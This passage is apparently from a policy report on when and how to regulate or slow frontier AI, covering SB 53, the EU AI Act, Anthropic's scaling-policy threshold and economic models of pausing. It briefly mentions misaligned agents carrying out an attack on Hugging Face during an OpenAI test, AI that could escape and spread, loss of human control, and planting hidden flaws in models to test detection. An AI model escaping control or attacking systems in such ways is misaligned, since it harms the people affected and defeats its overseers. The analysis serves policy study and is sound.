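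Casper and his co-authors propose fifteen regulatory goals, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Most of these would be consistent with the *Science* article. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 statement called for strong evidence for "highly committal" policy, while Casper's group says that rules meant to find the evidence should not have to meet that standard. Neither group specifies how much evidence would justify stopping a model's release.

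### The costs of early and late rules

Anthropic has itself written safety rules too early. Amodei says that when the company set fixed lists of requirements for future models, minor requirements were very likely to take up 95% of the compliance work. Meanwhile, some of the biggest sources of risk were missing from the list. Such mistakes are much harder to fix in a law than in a company's own policy.

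Amodei raised a similar objection to California's SB 1047 in 2024. Legislators had already dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Amodei still feared that badly drafted audit requirements could distract auditors from the core safety questions, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

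Companies can also comply with a rule without making anyone safer. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, gives an example in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). Legislators in Utah and Washington wanted AI companions to remind people, sometimes every hour, that they were using an AI tool. Frazier suspects that users would stop reading the reminders, including any that mattered. He wants lawmakers to collect data on whether a rule works, give it an expiry date, and intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". However, proof that an irreversible catastrophe is possible might come only when it happens.

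People on both sides worry that early rules will be hard to change. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) finds that from the printing press to ChatGPT, new technologies have repeatedly inspired wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established companies and discourage experiments. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation worries instead that Congress will adopt something too weak. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it warns that copying California's law nationally could fix in place a standard that cannot keep up with AI. Both fears arise because legislators seldom return to a subject soon after passing a law on it.

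As one remedy, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends scheduling periodic reviews in advance, so that regulators update a rule as they learn. For extreme risks, it advises them to describe the worst outcomes first and plan for them before any sign of them appears. It also warns that companies may respond by getting around a rule. SB 53, for instance, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer could avoid it by training just below that threshold. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called the threshold an acceptable starting point, warned that some powerful models might fall outside it and asked that regulators have the power to update the rules.

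Periodic review helps only with risks that develop more slowly than the review cycle. ARI points out that SB 53 does not provide for an emergency response. If officials learned from a company's disclosures that a catastrophe was imminent, the law would not give them the power to stop it. ARI wants federal experts to have that authority, and a plan for using it, before an emergency begins.

### If-then commitments and who decides

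An if-then commitment is meant to settle the response before the evidence arrives. For example, a developer might promise that if a model gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon, the developer will not release it without much stronger protection against misuse.

People with very different timelines can agree on a promise to respond once AI reaches a specified capability, because it gives those who expect the capability next year a safeguard in time and requires those who expect it in 2050 to give up almost nothing until then. But they will agree on the response only if they also agree that the threshold has been reached, and in most existing policies the developer decides that. The developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it loses money if it finds that the threshold has been reached.

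In November 2026 Anthropic showed how much interpretation this can involve. One threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company can meet it in two ways:

- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
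- Capabilities could improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. It must be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

The second condition applies if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the company was telling investors where its research is heading.

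Acting on expectations has a clear advantage, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the faster research has taken place. A company that waits for them will always act late. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. If the July models were already over the threshold, as METR thinks possible, the announcement came almost four months late. Zinner notes, though, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models were not over it.

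The disadvantage is that outsiders have even less to check. METR could examine past scores, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from publishing what it saw of the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic's forecast made it more cautious, but another company could use an equally private forecast to conclude that it had nothing to worry about.

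Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by employees and AI systems, and assessing alignment more systematically. It does not oblige the company to slow down. The policy also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Someone who heard only that an AI company had crossed a danger threshold might reasonably expect a more drastic response.

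The conditions can also change. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework and lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July. Frequent revision makes sense because the technology changes quickly, but a promise is weaker if the company that made it can also rewrite it.

An outside decision-maker would solve part of this problem but create a new one. A government can order a company to stop, but it may do so for poor reasons or without giving any. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The department cited national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. An if-then rule would bind a government too only if the law stated the trigger and someone independent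 confirmed that it had been met.

### How long rules take

California took 34 months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to enact SB 53, which was signed in September 2025. The last 12 months of that came after Governor Newsom vetoed a first attempt, SB 1047. No large AI company backed SB 53 until Anthropic did in September 2025, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). The result was a disclosure law, which is among the least burdensome kinds of regulation.

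If the tasks that AI agents can complete double in length every seven months, METR's long-run estimate, they will become about thirty times as long in the 34 months that legislators spend on a law like SB 53. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.5 months, they would become more than 800 times as long, though nobody knows whether that rate will last. A law that requires companies to test but lets an agency choose the tests would stay useful longer than one that specifies particular tests, which could be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

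The European Union started earlier and has taken longer. The main targets of its draft AI Act, unveiled on 21 April 2021, included real-time facial recognition and social scoring, according to Axios' *Tech shows that side effects aren't just for vaccines* (2021). The draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared. The Act came into force in August 2024, and duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

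Europe's experience supports both sides. As gradualists would predict, the early draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose models, the technology that now causes the most concern. But because the bill was already under way, legislators could add those models to it instead of starting again.

The US government moved faster in 2026 by avoiding legislation. In June President Trump issued an executive order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic came on 12 June, and the company had its two models back in service on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lawfare thought the government now had a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaimed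 one.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

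Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the standards are due.

| Measure | Starting point | Adopted | Takes effect | Legally binding? |
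|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Draft of April 2021 | In force August 2024 (39 months) | August 2025 (51 months) | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Draft of April 2021 | In force August 2024 (39 months) | August 2026 (63 months), or as late as December 2027 (79 months) if postponed as proposed | Yes |
| California SB 53 | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | September 2025 (34 months) | January 2026 (37 months) | Yes |
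| Commerce Department order to Anthropic | Not public | 12 June 2026 | At once | Yes |
| White House Accord | Not public | 29 September 2026 | First deadlines after 3 and 4 months | No |

The table gives only a rough comparison because the starting points differ. The two ordinary laws took about three years to adopt, while the executive branch acted within months or a single day. The faster measures were either voluntary or aimed at one company without a public explanation. No democracy has yet shown that it can pass a binding, general law on frontier AI as quickly as short timelines would require.

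### How Amodei's position changed in 2026

Dario Amodei argued for three different policies in nine months, and his reasons show how a gradualist can come to support a slowdown. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be one or two years away, although it could also take considerably longer. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He still thought the right place to start was transparency laws such as SB 53.

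His main reason was uncertainty. A company that believes in a risk can choose to pay for safeguards, but a law also imposes costs on people who think the risk is imaginary and might be right. Detailed rules for a poorly understood danger could become "safety theater" and provoke a backlash. Disclosure would show how serious the risks were, and legislators could then write narrow rules for the ones that proved real. If the evidence turned out to be very strong, he wanted equally strong rules.

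Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that this sequence did not fit Amodei's own forecast. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, noted that a light transparency law had taken almost three years to pass after ChatGPT's release, and he saw no reason to expect stricter rules in less than one. He argued that if Amodei was right about the danger, companies like Anthropic should be pushing for stronger regulation immediately.

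The timing supports Hashim. On Amodei's shortest timeline, powerful AI would arrive between January 2027 and January 2028. A binding law that took as long as SB 53 would arrive in late 2028, even if legislators had started work the day the essay appeared. But the stronger legislation Hashim favors would also be late unless legislatures worked much faster than before.

Hashim also complained that Amodei switched between defending transparency as the wise policy under uncertainty and defending it as the only one politicians would accept. Amodei used both defences again in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He cited Collingridge's dilemma and the danger of aiming laws at the wrong risks, but he also wrote that measures like transparency laws were "not enough" and had "felt like all that was possible". Supporters were right to ask only for transparency if it was the wise policy, but if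 it was only a political compromise, they could have asked for binding rules and settled for less.

By June he thought the time for transparency alone had passed. Claude Mythos Preview had shown in the spring that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. Because the danger was clearer, legislators were less likely to regulate the wrong thing. He also believed the government's early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

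He now proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they fly. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favouritism. He wrote that AI might need more aggressive rules if it came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

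Three months later, in September, Amodei did go further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He also thought extra time had become useful, whereas studying alignment on 2023 models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

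In both his January and June essays, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, but by June he considered the evidence strong enough for binding rules. In September he also revised his estimate of how fast AI was advancing, and with it his view of how much could go wrong before new rules took effect. To that extent he followed the gradualist method of tightening policy as the evidence grew. But the evidence came faster than any legislature could respond, and within eight months he went from asking for transparency laws to asking for a slowdown.

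The first step in his September plan needs no law. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, as banks sometimes do for government supervisors. Anthropic immediately committed to this. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its promises and would report incidents. That would address the main weakness of if-then commitments, provided the evaluators could publish their findings.

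The other two steps are an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of cooperation between companies would face legal obstacles and need government support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation, including speed limits on self-improving AI. Even his case for slowing AI down therefore depends partly on lawmakers acting faster than they have so far.

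## What economic models say about acting now or waiting

Whether a year of delay is worthwhile depends on what people would lose and learn by waiting. Economists' formal models of this choice give very different answers, and a small example shows why.

Suppose an AI system is safe with probability 0.9. If it is safe, it yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, using it yields no benefits and causes an irreversible loss, L. Society can use the system now or wait one period. Waiting gives up the first period's benefits, but if the system is dangerous, researchers discover this during the wait with probability q. If they find nothing, society uses the system in the second period.

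- Using the system now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1L, or 18 − 0.1L.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1(1 − q)L, or 9 − 0.1(1 − q)L.

Waiting is better only if the loss, L, is greater than 90/q, where q is the probability that waiting reveals the danger. The loss has to exceed 90 if waiting is certain to reveal the danger (q = 1), and 900 if the chance is one in ten (q = 0.1).

| Loss if the system is dangerous | Use now | Wait, q = 1 | Wait, q = 0.1 |
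|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 200 | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| 1,000 | −82 | 9 | −81 |

With a loss of 30, waiting gives up benefits of 9 to avoid an expected loss of 3, even if it would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. If the developer can also repair the damage, waiting makes even less sense, because using the system would then reveal the danger with little loss.

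If the loss is 200, someone who had to choose today between using the system and rejecting it forever would reject it and get nothing. If waiting is sure to reveal any danger, it is worth 9. This is the option value of waiting, the gain from keeping the choice open until society knows more, and it is zero if society would learn nothing by waiting.

In the last column, where the loss is 1,000, waiting is slightly better than immediate use, but never using the system is much better than either. If q is below one half, waiting is never the best of the three choices, because immediate use is better when the loss is small and never using the system is better when it is large. With a loss of 10,000, a pause followed by use is better than never using the system only if the pause would reveal the danger more than 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that tests on weaker systems would reveal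 it at all, which helps to explain why they want nobody to build superintelligence, while other slowdown advocates would settle for a temporary pause.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will one day cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none will come. Their confidence grows at the same rate however few sectors have adopted the technology, so adopting it cautiously doesn't slow learning.

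The best policy is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up later. In one illustration, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one does happen, it arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times the output of each affected sector, and leaves half of those sectors unable to switch back. The estimated chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40 years. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

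If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage from a disaster grows along with the technology's power, and because most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay hardly reduces them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

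Slowdown advocates could cite this result, but the policies Acemoglu and Lensman derive from it look more like gradualism. Firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they cause, and a tax that varies by sector can correct this. A government that cannot set such precise taxes can instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until its safety record improves, much as the EU's AI Act puts special duties on high-risk uses.

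In the model, the danger comes only from sectors that have adopted the technology. This assumption fits misuse and accidents in hospitals or banks better than it fits the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

### Learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. His model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes that people can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it, and that wider use makes any harm more likely to show.

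Suppose AI yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a one-in-four chance of being harmful, in which case it does 50 of damage per period. Society loses 2.5 on average by using it in the first period, but full use reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. Society then withdraws AI if it is harmful and otherwise gains another 10 in the second period, which adds 7.5 on average. The average total is a gain of 5, so adopting AI at once is worthwhile despite the average loss in the first period.

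If society cannot withdraw AI once it has adopted it, a harmful system causes a further net loss of 40 in the second period, or 10 on average, and the total falls to −5. Gans finds that optimists should adopt more slowly when adoption is irreversible, while moderate pessimists may still gain from a small trial.

Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning". The assumption fits medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as they do later. It fits less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change how its users behave over several years.

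*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes limited trials as a compromise, in which a developer first releases a model to a small group of users. A larger group is more likely to reveal a problem. In the paper's model, developers are also more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, which undermines the economist's usual remedy, a tax on the harm a product does to others. A developer convinced that its product is harmless expects to pay almost nothing, and the regulator cannot correct the tax because it does not know what the developer believes.

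Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a model can go straight to general release or needs a limited trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to approve wider release or withdraw the model. Germany and the United States already test self-driving cars in a similar way. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 was also a limited trial, though Anthropic decided on it without a regulator.

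The policies differ because the economists disagree about where the evidence will come from. If it will come with time or from laboratories, regulators should delay the most dangerous uses of AI, because waiting gives up some benefits but doesn't slow learning. If it will come only from use, waiting slows learning too, so regulators should permit early use, watch it closely and be ready to end it. Kapoor and Narayanan's view that flaws will first appear as small failures fits the second approach.

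That approach works only if a small trial cannot do much harm. A faulty medical chatbot will do far less harm with ten thousand users than with a hundred million. But a single copy of a system able to escape and spread could do as much damage as a full release.

### A speed limit for a firm that likes risk

In practice, people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. The firm and the regulator both learn more as the technology grows and as time passes, though the firm may know more than the regulator. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. The regulator does not know exactly how the firm learns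 or what it wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. A firm that stays within the limit pays nothing and does as it likes. The regulator revises the limit as it learns more.

Their first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't and goes as fast as the limit permits, society gets exactly the path the regulator would have chosen. If the firm knows more and chooses to go slower, it has learned something that would make even a risk-taker cautious, so the slower path is better for society too.

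The second theorem shows that, among policies that offer this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace halfway through. A firm that expects a regulator to back down can plan for that, so a rule the regulator will want to keep is more credible. The proof assumes that the technology has only a finite number of levels.

The theorems do not establish how fast AI should advance. A regulator who sees little danger could set a limit so high that no firm reaches it. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that AI may still be some way from needing any policy action. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in early June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face.

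The model also assumes a single firm and a regulator that can measure the level of the technology and stop the firm if it exceeds the limit. Competition and the length of the race can both matter a great deal. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who can skip safety precautions to move faster, at the risk of a setback that wipes out their winnings. If the prize is near and careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, safety rules improve the outcome only when carelessness carries a 33% to 78% chance of a setback. Above that range, developers are careful anyway, and below it, the benefits of speed outweigh the setbacks. When the prize is distant, developers have less reason to cut corners, and under some conditions regulators should even encourage risk.

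These thresholds would be far too permissive for a disaster that killed bystanders, because in Han and colleagues' model developers who suffer a setback lose only their winnings. But the model supports the view that a rule suited to a short race can be wrong for a long one.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Slowing down changes how much people know, but it can also change the danger itself. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. A laboratory takes this risk every month it runs a model capable of escaping. Step risk comes from each move to a new situation, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It depends on the number of moves, however long the laboratory waits between them.

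Suppose a company plans five new models. Each step to a new model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and running the latest model carries a risk of 0.5% a month. If each model lasts three months, the steps contribute 10 percentage points and the fifteen months of operation contribute 7.5, for a rough total of 17.5. If each model lasts six months, the steps still contribute 10 but operation contributes 15, for a total of 25. The total is higher because the slower pace adds months of exposure without reducing the risk per step or per month.

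The slower schedule makes sense only if people use the time well. If safety research in the extra months halved both risks, the total would be 12.5. A pause works similarly. It prevents new steps while it lasts, but existing models keep running.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger in every later AI model. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also simulates a case in which safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a limit on capability research that lengthens development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

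One exception is that a one-year pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research is useless. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later moves through the most dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. This result depends on the assumption that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one. If rushing makes a step more dangerous, the faster progress after the pause could add to the risk.

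### How much safety work 30 months allows

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. The calculation covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

1. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control.
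2. The regulator promises to keep the risk below about 5% a month across three companies. It also promises that no milestone will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival country cannot overtake. Development can therefore last at most 30 months.
3. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times.
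4. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The work needs at least 17.2 months.

Under Gan's assumptions, the safety research takes 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month limit, so it may be possible to keep both promises. But if the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it takes longer than 30 months, and no rule would make it possible to keep both.

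A real laboratory would need a larger margin because it also has to develop the models. Gan's solution is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the original development schedule. By then computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Under this plan, the laboratory can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, an 8% risk of catastrophe remains. Customers get nothing until development ends in month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years.

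The 18 months, the 75% and the year that a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. So is its estimate that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as a one-year pause and worked backwards from the 40% to calculate that each month of ordinary safety work would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. Gan writes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and presents the numbers as consequences of the Project's judgements.

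The time needed for safety work can depend heavily on the starting risk. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10% for comparable outcomes. If the full-speed risk were 10%, and the monthly limit and research productivity were unchanged, a little over six months of safety work could be enough. Gan instead tightens the limit in proportion to the risk, so the required time stays the same.

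The model also bears on the dispute over whether to pause now or when AI is more capable. With Gan's standard assumptions, a one-year pause for safety work is most valuable at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting is better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to later ones. The best time to start is then just after month nine, but waiting until then only lowers the risk left after the pause from 30% to 27%. On these numbers, whether safety research works matters much more than when the pause begins. But a pause that starts after about month 17 adds to the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to benefit from the research.

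### The human cost of delay

Gan counts the services that customers lose by waiting, but not the people who might die in the meantime. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 0.7% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, then for each year of delay, up to 60 million people would die who could have been saved.

A year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Gan's early safety pause would reduce it by much more than that, but Gan's year-long slowdown of capability research would raise it if safety research achieved nothing. The figure of 60 million is an upper limit, because even a superintelligence might need years to develop treatments, and hospitals would need more time to deliver them.

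Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case for counting these deaths. It compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Here the condition is ageing and disease, so refusing the operation is not safe either. The analysis is "person-affecting", meaning it considers only what is good for people who already exist.

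The simplest model compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and a superintelligence that goes well would extend this to 1,400 by curing ageing. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%. Bostrom's simplest model gives the same threshold.

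The 97% comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, while the 0.7 points comes from comparing superintelligence this year with superintelligence next year. Someone who would accept a 50% risk rather than never have superintelligence should still wait a year if waiting would reduce the risk to 45%.

Bostrom's fuller models account for progress in safety research, a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and the possibility that each extra year is worth less in a very long life. He finds that high risks of catastrophe are still often worth accepting. Giving priority to the people who are worst off shortens the best timeline further. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". PauseAI instead wants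 a halt before developers reach human-level AI.

Future generations are the largest omission. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* begins with a note that its analysis leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk and other factors that would matter to an overall judgement. A person-affecting view gives no weight to the billions of future lives that extinction would prevent. If those lives count, even a small reduction in risk could justify decades of delay.

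Some critics object to how people will use *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic described the paper's calculation as technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy, and predicted that people would quote it as a reason to speed up. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately.

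The surgery comparison also has a weakness, because a patient can refuse an operation, while a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk for everyone. Even people who care only about their own survival would disagree about the timing. An 80-year-old may have no other chance of a longer life, but a 20-year-old can wait 30 years for a safer attempt.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent when deploying AGI, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a safer system might lead a selfish developer to take a gamble it would otherwise have avoided.

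### Growth against survival

Bostrom's gains come mainly from longer lives. The economist Charles Jones considered AI's effect on income in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), using a model in which AI speeds up economic growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, whether AI is worth using depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to the well-being money can buy.

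The risk of extinction worth accepting for higher income depends heavily on whether well-being has an upper limit. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of well-being. If well-being increases with the logarithm of income, a tenfold rise in income brings it to 8.3 and would be worth up to a 28% risk of extinction. A thousandfold rise brings it to 12.9 and the acceptable risk to 54%. Suppose instead that well-being is 7 minus 1 divided by income, with today's income counted as 1. It still starts at 6, but it can never reach 7. The acceptable risk is then 13% for a tenfold rise and just over 14% for a thousandfold rise, and no amount of growth makes it much higher.

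Someone who thinks extra money matters less and less as people get richer should be cautious, however much growth AI promises. Longer lives are different because an extra century of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the century before it. This helps explain why Bostrom accepts such high risks. It also makes forecasts of medical progress a stronger argument for risking extinction than forecasts of economic growth.

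### Disputed inputs and possible measurements

| Input | Slowdown advocates who fear extinction | Gradualists | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an irreversible disaster | High if anyone builds superintelligence soon | Low, or too uncertain to justify drastic measures | None that is direct |
| Chance of detecting the danger in time | Low, because weak systems may not show it | Higher, because flaws first cause small failures | How many deliberately planted flaws testers find |
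| Harm from a limited trial | Possibly unlimited | Small and repairable | Containment tests, for current models only |
| Productivity of safety research | Disputed: high for Amodei, very low for Yudkowsky and Soares | Less important than defences outside the model | Repeated tests before and after safety work |
| Benefits lost in a year of delay | Small compared with extinction | Large enough to need a strong justification | Partly, from records of adoption and health |
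| Value of future lives | Often very large | Seldom part of the argument | None, because it is a moral judgement |

The chance of detecting the danger, q in the first example, is one of the easier inputs to study. Researchers can train hidden flaws into models, give the models to testers who don't know what the flaws are, and count how many the testers find. Finding few would weaken the case for a short pause followed by release, but finding most would be less conclusive, because researchers choose the planted flaws and a very capable system might develop one nobody thought of.

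The productivity of safety research is harder to measure but affects Gan's results more. OpenAI's test based on the July attack is an example of such a measurement, but it tracks progress on only one known failure. A regulator would need similar results for many kinds of failure, and evidence that safeguards developed on one model still work on the next.

Even a rough measurement of productivity would help, because a regulator needs to know only the minimum. In Gan's scenario, a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay if it can rule out productivity below 69% of the assumed level, but not if productivity might be as low as half that level. If the minimum rises to the full assumed level, the cost to customers over five years falls from 13% to about 4%.

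Gradualists cannot easily argue that a pause would sacrifice large benefits. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that firms and hospitals take decades to absorb new technology, those organisations would lose little from a year's pause in frontier AI development, because they could spend it learning to use the models they already have. The loss would be much larger if superintelligence would quickly cure the main causes of death, but anyone who expects that already accepts much of the slowdown advocates' view of how powerful AI will become.

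## What a pause or slowdown would achieve, and whether rivals would join

The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time and on whether competitors use it to overtake. In 2026, supporters of a slowdown turned the idea into rules that a government could enforce and that address some of the objections people raised to a pause in 2023. But if the United States slowed alone, it might stay ahead of China for only about a year.

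### What the extra time is for

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) identifies three abilities that safe development depends on: making new capabilities safe, judging how risky they are, and holding them back when necessary. Holding capabilities back helps only if the other two abilities improve in the meantime.

A pause or slowdown would give researchers more time to study existing models before stronger ones replace them. Some safety experiments also need a lot of computing power, and a company that trains fewer new models has more available for them.

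Security is another reason to slow down. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies are not on track to protect their models from a hostile government. If Chinese spies can copy a model soon after an American company trains it, the United States gains little by building it quickly. A company that improved its security while slowing its research could end up with a longer lead.

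A year might be long enough to pass a law if legislators had earlier work to build on. California, for example, enacted SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill. Governments could also use the year to hire and train inspectors.

The public also needs time to prepare. Fist and Khan note that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, the same delay will leave the public much further behind the companies. Slowing frontier development would give software developers more time to fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them, and health agencies more time to prepare for engineered diseases.

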